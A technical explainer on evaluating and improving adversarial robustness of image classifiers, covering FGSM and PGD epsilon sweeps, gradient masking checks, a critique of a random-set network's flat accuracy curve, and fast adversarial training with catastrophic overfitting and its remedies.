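Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) ran a similar sweep on photographs in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both with ordinary ImageNet training. The ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learns which patches to relate to one another. The test images were the 3,925 validation pictures of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. PGD used ten steps of epsilon/4 from a random start.

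| Epsilon | ResNet-50, FGSM | ResNet-50, PGD | ViT-B/16, FGSM | ViT-B/16, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2/255 | 92.3% | 13.0% | 91.1% | 17.6% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 7.3% | 86.5% | 4.2% |
| 6/255 | 92.6% | 5.1% | 84.3% | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | 92.9% | 3.7% | 83.1% | 0.8% |
| 10/255 | 93.5% | 3.3% | 82.8% | 0.3% |
| 12/255 | 93.7% | 2.6% | 82.3% | 0.3% |

The ResNet-50 keeps an accuracy above 92% at every epsilon under FGSM, but PGD makes it misclassify 87% of the images at 2/255, the smallest perturbation in the test. FGSM alone would therefore make the model look more robust than it is. The ten easy classes probably help models withstand FGSM, because a perturbed image of a church, for example, has no similar class to be mistaken for. Räber and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random images from the full ImageNet set, where clean accuracy was only about 80%,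 and found broadly the same trends.

FGSM is also unreliable for ranking the two networks. At 2/255, the ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than the transformer under FGSM but less accurate under PGD. Räber and colleagues conclude that the transformer is less robust and less accurate in every test without a defence, but their own PGD results at 2/255 contradict this. At 8/255, the transformer is less accurate under PGD, at 0.8% against 3.7%, but both accuracies are too low for a useful comparison of robustness.

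### Why a larger epsilon can make FGSM weaker

The ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM rises from 92.2% at an epsilon of 4/255 to 93.7% at 12/255. An optimal attack could not produce this rise, because a limit of 12/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows. FGSM can't choose a smaller perturbation when it would work better, because it moves every pixel value by the full epsilon, except where clamping shortens the step or the gradient is zero.

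The first-order approximation predicts that the loss keeps rising in proportion to epsilon. Adding the next term shows how this can fail:

change in loss ≈ epsilon × L1 norm of g + ½ × epsilon² × c

Here c is the curvature of the loss along the FGSM direction. If c is negative, the loss rises more and more slowly as epsilon grows, peaks and then falls. Suppose the L1 norm is 100 and c is −5,000. The loss rises by 1.0 at an epsilon of 0.02, about five brightness levels, but at 0.04 the rise is zero. A real loss surface is less regular, but the mechanism is the same. Some entries of the gradient change sign along the way, and FGSM keeps changing those pixels in the original direction, which now lowers the loss. PGD recomputes the gradient and can reverse the direction.

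Kurakin and colleagues observed this limit in 2016. Their networks misclassified more than a fifth of the ImageNet images without any attack. FGSM added about 40 percentage points of error at an epsilon of 2/255, or two brightness levels, and only about six more at 32/255.

Their one-step attack towards the least likely class became weaker at the largest epsilon. On an ordinary Inception v3, accuracy was 30.8% at 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. The final rise of 2.3 points is several times the margin of error. When they took small steps towards the same class and recomputed the gradient each time, accuracy on an equivalent network was 23.3%, 5.5%, 1.8% and 0.7% at the same four values. More damaging perturbations therefore existed within the larger limits, but a single step didn't reach them.

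The evaluator can strengthen FGSM by also trying shorter steps in the same direction. This means scaling the perturbation by ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and counting the image as a failure if any of the four versions changes its predicted label. The extra steps need no extra gradients. If a failure at a smaller epsilon also counts as a failure at every larger one, the accuracy curve can never rise as epsilon grows. This attack is stronger than plain FGSM, so the results should list it under its own name.

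### Choosing an epsilon from accuracy and visibility

The next table shows accuracy and visibility at the same values of epsilon. The visibility results come from one-second comparisons by Laidlaw and colleagues, corrected for false alarms, and from ratings collected by Shah and colleagues.

| Epsilon | FGSM accuracy, Inception v3 (Kurakin and colleagues) | PGD accuracy, ResNet-50 (Räber and colleagues) | PSNR before clamping, FGSM | Saw a difference in one second | Found it annoying |
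|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 40.7% | 13.0% | 42.1 dB | about 3% | at most 7.5% |
| 4/255 | 39.0% | 7.3% | 36.1 dB | about 7% | at most 22% |
| 8/255 | 37.9% | 3.7% | 30.1 dB | about 36% | at most 48% |
| 16/255 | 36.7% | not tested | 24.0 dB | not tested | 54% to 77% |

The columns come from different images, networks and attacks, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't give an answer that holds for every classifier. An evaluator should fill in the same columns for their own classifier, using the images from their viewing test.

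An evaluator may want to show that a perturbation can fool an ordinary network without attracting attention, and might accept a change that fewer than 10% of people notice at a glance. That limit rules out 8/255. Of the two smaller values, 2/255 is the better choice, because PGD at that size leaves only 13.0% of the ResNet-50's labels correct. Moving to 8/255 would lower accuracy by another 9.3 points but make people about twelve times as likely to notice the change.

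Comparing defences calls for a different epsilon, one that leaves accuracy well between zero and clean accuracy so that the networks have room to differ. At 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary transformer both have near-zero accuracy, but adversarially trained networks do not. Epsilon must still be small enough for people to name what the perturbed picture shows.

On MNIST, however, the changes become visible before FGSM makes the networks mislabel most digits. Inkawhich judges that the changes start to become evident at an epsilon of 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3, although people can still read the digits. At 0.15, the two networks above still label 60% to 78% of the digits correctly under FGSM. The argument for using an epsilon large enough to cause mostly wrong labels is therefore that people can still read the digits, even though the changes are plainly visible.

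It is best to choose epsilon before looking at the accuracy results and still publish the whole curve of accuracy against epsilon. Otherwise, researchers can pick the value at which their defence looks best.

### Where 8/255 and 4/255 come from

The customary limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, was already common in 2018. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Of the six that used CIFAR-10, five had a limit of 0.031, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and one had a limit of 0.015. The paper converts 0.031 to 8/256, which is within half a percent of 8/255.

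Researchers still use this value mainly because it makes results comparable, and later leaderboards adopted it. It is not the size at which people begin to notice a perturbation. Instructed viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's bird survey spotted most perturbations of this size, although Athalye and his co-authors assume that images this close together look identical.

The origin of 4/255 on ImageNet is harder to trace. Kurakin and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels in 2016 without singling any of them out. One of the two ImageNet defences in the 2018 tests used 0.031 and the other used an L2 limit, so the field had not yet settled on 4/255. A practical argument for a smaller limit on larger images is that the same epsilon gives the attacker more small changes to add up. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. That may explain why the smaller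 value is useful, but it doesn't show that people chose it for this reason.

### Checks on a finished sweep

Most faults leave a mark on the curves.

| Expected result | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|
| All three attacks give the clean count at epsilon 0 | A fault in the preprocessing, the clamp or the evaluation mode |
| FGSM lowers accuracy more than noise | A sign error, the wrong weights, or a gradient that is zero or misleading |
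| PGD lowers accuracy at least as much as FGSM | Too few steps, steps that are too short or too long, or a search that gets stuck |
| Accuracy under PGD keeps falling as epsilon grows | Steps that can't reach the limit, or gradients equal to zero |
| A strong attack reaches 0% at a large epsilon | An attack that fails for some reason other than robustness |
| PGD does better than attacks that don't use the gradient | If it does worse, the gradient is misleading it |

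A strong enough attack must bring accuracy to zero when epsilon is large. At an epsilon of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, the attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives them all the same label, which is right for only 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. At an epsilon of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, so any classifier that can return at least two labels can be fooled on every image. FGSM may not reach zero even then, because its single step may not land on an image that the classifier gets wrong. This test therefore needs PGD or a stronger attack.

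A flat FGSM curve doesn't prove that the gradient is misleading. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Räber and colleagues had a flat curve, yet PGD reduced its accuracy to 2.6%. The check on rising epsilon should therefore use an attack with many steps. High accuracy under FGSM with almost none under PGD passes every comparison in the table, but it makes the FGSM figure worthless as a measure of robustness. Catastrophic overfitting during training can also cause this pattern.

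Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is another sign of a problem. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images and measured 88.7% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, compared with 76.6% on clean images. The network had learned to predict the true label from the perturbation.

Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each leaves an accuracy of 60%, so the attacks look equally strong and the classifier moderately robust. But an attacker could try both, and only 30 images survive that. Robust accuracy under a set of attacks is the share of images that survive all of them:

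robust accuracy = average over images of (1 if every attack fails, otherwise 0)

They also recommend three separate attacks using at least 10,000 noise draws per image, a method that needs no gradients, and perturbations computed on a similar but undefended network. Adding close variants of PGD is much less useful. Räber and colleagues ran one that differs from their PGD only in starting from the clean image. Accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than two percentage points at every epsilon on both undefended networks.

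Carlini and colleagues say that an evaluation should never rely on FGSM alone. They also warn against treating their checklist as a pass-or-fail test, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences known in 2019, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the input gradient misleads the attack, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. The damaging perturbations still exist within epsilon, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye and his co-authors use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and they distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

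- Shattered gradients come from an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, or from numerical errors. The attacker runs the operation normally when classifying the image but replaces it with a smooth substitute during backpropagation.
- Stochastic gradients come from a classifier that randomly alters the image or its own layers. A gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
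- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network repeatedly, each time on its previous output. Backpropagation through such a long chain gives values close to zero or far too large. The attacker rewrites the image in terms of another variable, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

If a preprocessing step returns almost the same image it receives, the attacker can use the identity function as the smooth substitute and treat the step's derivative as 1. Using the substitute for classification as well can ruin the attack, because the gradient then comes from the wrong point. Doing so made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend, Song and colleagues' defence based on PixelCNN. With the substitute used only in backpropagation, the attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% at an epsilon of 0.031.

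Seven of the nine ICLR defences depended on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, all within the limits that the original papers had claimed. Without any added adversarial training, five of the seven had an accuracy of 5% or less under attack. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was not among the seven and kept an accuracy of 47%. The sample covers one conference from 2018, so the proportion may not apply to newer defences, but peer reviewers did not catch the problem in these seven.

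Measured robustness can depend heavily on whether the attacker's gradient accounts for the defence. Räber and colleagues tested JPEG compression as one defence, compressing each perturbed image at a quality setting of 25 before classifying it. Under repeated gradient-sign steps at 8/255, the ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 4.0% without any defence. With compression, its accuracy was 98.5% when the attack ignored the compression and 21.0% when the attack used a differentiable version of JPEG and passed the gradient through it. Accounting for compression in the attack therefore reduced the defence's benefit from about 94 percentage points to 17.

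The MNIST study contains a smaller example. Hummel and colleagues rounded the PGD images at 0.15 to 16 brightness levels, which raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. They computed the perturbations on the network without the rounding step, and they present the result only as an illustration. An attacker who knew about the rounding could treat its derivative as 1 and would probably undo some of the 14-point gain.

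Athalye and his co-authors list five warning signs of masking:

1. One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 draws or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
5. Raising epsilon doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

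They caution that the list may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise into a network, and argue that the five signs do not cover every form of masking. Finding one of the signs is therefore a good reason to doubt a result, but masking is still possible when none of them appear.

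### A random-set network with a flat curve

*Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Manchingal, 2025), reports results that need these checks. It introduces a random-set network, which assigns a degree of belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes, so it can represent uncertainty about which class is right. The table compares this network with an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

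| Epsilon | Ordinary network, FGSM | Ordinary network, PGD | Random-set network, FGSM | Random-set network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.08% | 92.08% | 93.53% | 93.53% |
| 0.005 | 41.54% | 23.82% | 63.42% | 60.23% |
| 0.01 | 20.88% | 2.47% | 61.73% | 59.98% |
| 0.02 | 9.18% | 0.04% | 61.67% | 59.97% |
| 0.03 | 5.81% | 0% | 61.53% | 59.97% |
| 0.04 | 4.43% | 0% | 61.12% | 59.97% |
| 0.05 | 4.05% | 0% | 60.35% | 59.97% |

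Manchingal interprets the steady accuracy as robustness and explains in the thesis that the random-set network makes many correct predictions with such confidence that the loss and its gradient are zero, so neither attack affects them.

That explanation describes gradient masking. When the gradient for an image is zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM adds nothing to the image and PGD adds nothing at any step. The classifier receives the original image and labels it correctly, so for these images the table reports clean accuracy as accuracy under attack.

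The shape of the curve fits this reading. About a third of the labels become wrong at an epsilon of 0.005, little more than one brightness level. When epsilon then increases tenfold, PGD fools the network on only 26 more of the 10,000 images. A truly robust network would normally lose accuracy gradually, because some images lie closer to a decision boundary than others. The sharp drop and plateau suggest that images with a usable gradient fail almost at once, while about 6,000 have no gradient and are never changed by the attack. On MNIST, PGD accuracy also levels off, at about 89%.

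The network passes the comparison between PGD and FGSM, since PGD is slightly stronger at every epsilon, but it fails the check on rising epsilon. The sweep stops at an epsilon of 0.05, so the results don't establish whether accuracy ever reaches zero. The thesis tests Gaussian noise on MNIST, but only with standard deviations of 0.2 and above, at least four times the largest epsilon in the attack results.

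PGD takes ten steps of 1/255 from the original image, which can change a pixel value by at most 0.039, so the attack can't reach a limit of 0.04 or 0.05. The last two rows should therefore be identical under PGD, and they are identical for the ordinary network and the random-set network on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, the accuracy of the thesis's ensemble model falls from 3.78% to 0.93% between those rows, which the stated settings don't explain.

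Five further tests would help to separate robustness from masking:

1. Count the test images whose input gradient is zero everywhere. Masking predicts about 6,000 on CIFAR-10, nearly all of them among the survivors.
2. Repeat PGD with a loss that doesn't flatten out when the network is confident, such as the gap between the two highest scores before the final activation.
3. Compute perturbations on the ordinary network and classify them with the random-set network.
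4. Run an attack that uses only the network's outputs.
5. Extend the sweep to 0.5 and 1.

If any of the first four attacks or counts gives an accuracy below the plateau, the evaluator should report the lower figure. An image does not count as robust if even one perturbation within 0.03 changes its predicted label. If accuracy stays close to 60% under all these attacks and falls to zero at the largest epsilon values, the evidence for real robustness is much stronger. Until someone runs these tests, 59.97% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy at 0.03, and the true value could be close to zero.

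### Standings under AutoAttack

The leaderboard RobustBench accepts only classifiers that use no randomness and run no optimisation loop, to keep masking out of its AutoAttack rankings. AutoAttack also flags results that may be too high. The maintainers accept results from attacks designed for a specific defence, and they look for the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has reached.

A copy of the CIFAR-10 rankings from about 2024 survives in *Initial Query*, a language-model prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website. At 8/255, the two leading networks had these results:

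| Network | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Both used 50 million additional synthetic images in training. Their 0.38-point difference is smaller than the margin of error of either result on 10,000 images, about 0.9 points. Newer networks may have overtaken both, so anyone citing the record should check the live leaderboard and give the date.

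These figures are well above the 47% that Athalye and his co-authors measured for adversarial training in 2018, although the attacks differ. The leading network still loses 22 points to perturbations of eight brightness levels. An accuracy of about 60% at 0.03 would put the thesis's random-set network within 11 or 12 points of the leader, even though its published recipe includes neither the 50 million extra images nor any adversarial training.

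## Training on fast gradient sign images at a fixed epsilon

The form of adversarial training that needs the least computation perturbs every batch of training images with FGSM and keeps epsilon fixed throughout. It takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. Its two known failures, label leaking and catastrophic overfitting, can both produce high accuracy under FGSM, so an evaluator who measures only that accuracy can mistake a failed run for a success.

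### One training step

1. Take a batch of training images on the 0 to 1 scale, with their correct labels, after any random cropping or flipping.
2. Compute the input gradient of each image with the current weights.
3. Build the FGSM images from these gradients. From here on, treat the perturbed batch as fixed data.
4. Clear any weight gradients left over from step 2.
5. Run the perturbed batch through the network, compute the loss against the same labels and backpropagate it to the weights.
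6. Update the weights. The next batch gets its perturbations from the new weights.

```
for x, y in batches:
    g     = gradient(cross_entropy(model(standardise(x)), y), x)
    x_adv = clamp(x + epsilon * sign(g), 0, 1)
    clear_weight_gradients()
    loss  = cross_entropy(model(standardise(x_adv)), y)
    update_weights(loss)
```

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, and this loop needs two of each. With ten-step PGD in place of FGSM, it needs eleven of each.

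Because step 3 holds the perturbation fixed, training doesn't account for how the attack changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it couldn't anyway, since the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They also tried differentiable perturbations, including small rotations of the image, but these improved the network much less.

### The mixed objective of 2014

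The original method trained on clean and perturbed images together:

loss = α × loss(x) + (1 − α) × loss(x + epsilon × sign(g))

Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. The mixed objective needs no extra pass, because the backward pass for the attack can also compute the clean half of the weight gradients. When it does, the code skips step 4.

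On MNIST, adversarial training with an epsilon of .25 lowered the maxout network's error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits, which could be chance. The results for a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, are better evidence. Its clean error fell from 1.14% with ordinary training to an average of 0.782% over five adversarially trained runs, or about 36 fewer mistakes.

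Training on FGSM images reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size barely changed it. The network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong labels.

The 17.9% error rate applies only to FGSM and may be too low. FGSM images computed on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than images computed on the adversarially trained network itself. Gradients from a different network should make a weaker attack, so this is a mild sign of gradient masking. No one could check the network with PGD at the time, because PGD came into use for this purpose three years later.

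For logistic regression, the perturbed half of the objective has an exact form. FGSM lowers the score of the true class by epsilon times the L1 norm of the weights, so the loss becomes:

log(1 + exp(epsilon × L1 norm of w − y × score))

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the same norm to the loss, but the adversarial penalty nearly vanishes once the classifier is confident, while the weight decay penalty does not. In the 784-input example, the FGSM shift of 1.568 raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.02 on an image with a score of 1, but only from 0.002 to 0.012 on an image with a score of 6. Goodfellow and colleagues found that weight decay with a coefficient of just .0025 left a maxout network stuck at more than 5% error on its training images, while adversarial training with an epsilon of .25 worked well.

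### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images, and it was about 12 percentage points more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. They called this label leaking.

The label leaks because FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, so the signs of the perturbation depend on that label. In the extreme case of logistic regression, each class has a fixed pattern, and a program could identify the digit from that pattern alone. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but it is present in every perturbed training image and always agrees with the label, so the network can reduce its training loss by detecting it.

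If a network is more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, an evaluator can check whether label leaking is the cause by recomputing the attack from the predicted label instead of the true one. Images that the network gets wrong then carry a clue to the wrong class, so the extra accuracy should disappear. A targeted step towards a randomly chosen class is a stricter test, because its formula doesn't use the true label for any image. Building the training perturbations in the same way removes the direct clue to the true label.

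### How catastrophic overfitting develops

Accuracy under FGSM can also exceed clean accuracy because of a more serious problem, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM images suddenly loses all resistance to PGD. Eric Wong and co-authors identified it in 2020. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images), while the network continued to resist FGSM.

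Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, traced how the loss around an image changes during such a run:

1. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line between the original image and the FGSM image. One step therefore lands close to the worst point within epsilon, and accuracy is similar under FGSM and PGD.
2. Training lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches, which all lie exactly one epsilon-sized step away. Nothing keeps the loss low in between. It begins to rise and fall again before the step ends.
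3. The FGSM step now passes over this bump and lands where the loss is low. On some images the loss is even lower than on the original.
4. Training on these harmless images doesn't flatten the bump, and can make it steeper. The points under it cross the decision boundary and get wrong labels.
5. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient, so it stops at the bump. Accuracy under PGD drops to about zero.

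When a network is trained on FGSM images at a fixed epsilon, its accuracy varies with the test epsilon in an unusual way. Teymourian and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet variant, on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255 and tested it at other values. The table compares FGSM training with ten-step PGD training.

| Test epsilon | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
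|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

When a network is trained with FGSM, its accuracy under FGSM rises from 38% to 91% as epsilon grows from 3/255 to 5/255. This happens because the loss along the FGSM direction peaks near the smaller step and has fallen again by the larger one. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, because the network is robust to FGSM at some step lengths but not at others.

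Researchers still disagree about why training collapses this way. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it with a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern instead of the object. In this account, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger, so the collapse is closely related to label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. The two accounts describe different aspects of the same event, so both could be correct.

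A larger epsilon makes collapse more likely. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on ImageNet with plain FGSM. Accuracy under PGD was 38.21% at an epsilon of 2/255 and 25.86% at 4/255, but only 0.08% at 6/255. Clean accuracy was almost the same at 4/255 (48.50%) and 6/255 (48.55%), so measuring it alone would not have revealed the collapse.

Whether training collapses also depends on the network and the data. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with FGSM on CIFAR-10, and it didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 25.41% under FGSM and 25.39% under PGD. The same design did collapse on PathMNIST, a collection of small colour images of bowel tissue in nine classes, where its accuracy was 82.40% under FGSM but 8.15% under PGD.

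### Four remedies compared

**Random start.** Wong and co-authors add uniform noise between −epsilon and +epsilon to the image, compute the gradient there and take a step of 10/255 for an epsilon of 8/255. They then clip the total change to epsilon. The method takes the same compute as plain FGSM and makes the perturbations less predictable. It often works at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but not reliably. Over three runs with a standard ResNet-18, Teymourian and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 15.95% under PGD with a standard deviation of 21.98 points, which fits one run near 47% and two that collapsed to near zero. de Jorge and colleagues state that the method fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, yet they also report 46.08% for it there. At a training epsilon of 12/255, they report zero accuracy.

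**Gradient alignment.** Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion attack the curvature directly. Their method, GradAlign, compares the input gradient at the original image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy, and adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (1 − cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

If the loss is linear, the gradients match and the penalty is zero. The weight λ was 0.2 in the tests below. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, and de Jorge and colleagues estimate that training takes three times as much computation in total as FGSM training.

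N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues, adds random noise between −2 × epsilon and +2 × epsilon to each pixel, takes a full FGSM step of epsilon from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the total perturbation back to epsilon. They show that clipping removes much of the attack. If the noise has already raised a pixel by 0.8 × epsilon and the FGSM step would raise it further, clipping leaves only 0.2 × epsilon for the step.

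N-FGSM therefore trains on images outside the nominal limit. At an epsilon of 8/255, a pixel value can change by up to 24/255, and about half of the values change by more than 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had suggested that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. N-FGSM makes it larger and still avoids collapse in most settings, which is strong evidence against that explanation. The amount of noise matters. With noise of 1 × epsilon, de Jorge and colleagues measured 49.68% accuracy under PGD for a step of 1.25 × epsilon, but zero for a step of 1.5 × epsilon.

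**An adaptive step.** SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, measures how much the gradient changes across the step and shortens the next step if it changes a lot. The measure is a ratio:

r = (sum over pixels of sign(g) × g') / (L1 norm of g)

Here g is the gradient before the step and g' the gradient at the perturbed image. On a straight slope the two are equal and r is 1. If the loss has started to fall again, r is negative. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the longest allowed step for the next batch to:

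longest step = 0.02 / (1 − v), but at most 2 × epsilon

With epsilon at 8/255, the limit is at its maximum of 16/255 whenever v is above about 0.68. When v is 0, it is 0.02, or about five brightness levels. Each pixel value moves from a random starting point by a random amount between zero and the limit. Training already computes both gradients, so the method adds almost no computation.

The next table gives results from Teymourian and colleagues at 8/255. Except in the WideResNet-28 column, the network is PreActResNet-18.

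| Training method | Forward / backward passes | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 on WideResNet-28, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 2 / 2 | 83.80% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| Random start | 2 / 2 | 82.61% | 47.16% | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 82.40% | 47.02% | 42.49% | 43.63% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 43.95% | 45.26% | 1.90% |
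| SORA | 2 / 2 | 79.90% | 48.64% | 43.83% | 44.96% | 35.54% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 / 11 | 79.37% | 50.60% | 46.15% | 47.17% | 50.70% |

The pass count understates the cost of GradAlign, because it leaves out the second differentiation.

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and SORA have nearly the same accuracy under attack. This is unsurprising, since SORA used its longest step almost throughout training and so rarely adapted it. PGD training raises accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points but takes five and a half times as many passes.

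On PathMNIST, SORA is the only single-step method in the table that keeps a useful level of robustness, but Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings on that dataset. Raising one of them, a constant, from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. N-FGSM also improves with tuning. Halving its step raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, although it lost nine points on CIFAR-10 with the same change. On TissueMNIST, a second medical dataset on which Teymourian and colleagues did no further tuning, N-FGSM was slightly ahead of SORA under AutoAttack, with 48.15% against 47.06% at an epsilon of 3/255. These results support using SORA on difficult data but don't establish that it needs no tuning.

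For a new project at 8/255, N-FGSM is the simplest method to try first. If it collapses, two-step PGD is a reasonable fallback. Two-step PGD needs three forward and three backward passes, and it reached 40.84% accuracy on PathMNIST under AutoAttack, higher than SORA.

### The cost of a larger training epsilon

Teymourian and colleagues also trained N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at four values of epsilon. They don't state the epsilon of the PGD test, but the results only make sense if they tested each network at its training epsilon. Their separate test of an N-FGSM network at several values of epsilon confirms this. Interpolating between its results at 5/255 and 9/255 gives 48.6% at 8/255, almost exactly the 48.73% in the second row below. The last column interpolates that network's results in the same way.

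| Training epsilon | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at the training epsilon | PGD accuracy of the network trained at 8/255, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | about 65% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | about 49% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | about 32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | about 18% |

Raising the training epsilon from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 26 points. PGD accuracy falls from 66.44% to 29.23% because the attack in the last row is four times as large, not because of the training. Training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raises accuracy against that larger attack by about 12 points and lowers clean accuracy by 18.

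Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how large the attacks will be. Under PGD at 5/255, the network trained at 8/255 still labels 61.35% of the images correctly, while the network trained at 16/255 labels only 61.20% correctly with no attack. The larger training epsilon therefore brings no benefit against perturbations of five brightness levels or fewer.

Training at a larger epsilon than the test uses also loses more clean accuracy than it gains in accuracy under attack. When de Jorge and colleagues tried this with GradAlign and tested at 8/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.29%.

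High clean accuracy at a large training epsilon can be a warning that the model is not robust. MultiGrad changes only those pixels whose gradient signs agree at several random starting points. Training with it at 16/255 gave 74.87% accuracy on clean images, well above N-FGSM, but zero accuracy under PGD.

### What to log in each epoch

The training loss doesn't reveal a collapse, because it is computed on FGSM images, which the network still classifies correctly. To detect one, an evaluator needs a few measurements on a fixed set of held-out images, separate from the test set. These should use the training epsilon unless the table gives another value.

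| Quantity | Healthy run | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Changes by a few points per epoch | Near zero |
| Accuracy under FGSM | A few points above PGD | Far above PGD, sometimes above clean accuracy |
| Accuracy under FGSM at a quarter, half and three quarters of epsilon | Falls steadily as the step grows | Dips and rises again |
| Share of images whose loss falls after the FGSM step | Close to zero | Much higher |
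| Cosine between the input gradients before and after the step | Stable | Drops towards zero |
| Average size of the input gradient | Low | Larger by several orders of magnitude |

PGD accuracy is the essential measurement. With 1,000 held-out images, a drop of ten points or more between epochs is well beyond the margin of error and is worth checking immediately. The test adds about a tenth to the computation for an FGSM epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

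Logging once per epoch catches a collapse only after it has happened. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports no consistent warning in epoch-level records. The cosine is the best candidate for an early alarm. Training already computes both gradients, so logging their cosine for every batch adds almost no computation. In one run by Teymourian and colleagues, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. At 128 images per batch, that is about an eighth of a CIFAR-10 epoch.

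Sources disagree about whether the share of images with a falling loss also predicts the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a few such images before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues saw the share climb only after the accuracies had separated. Both findings can be true if the first such images are too rare to be noticeable in a batch, so it is safer to use the share to confirm a collapse than to predict one.

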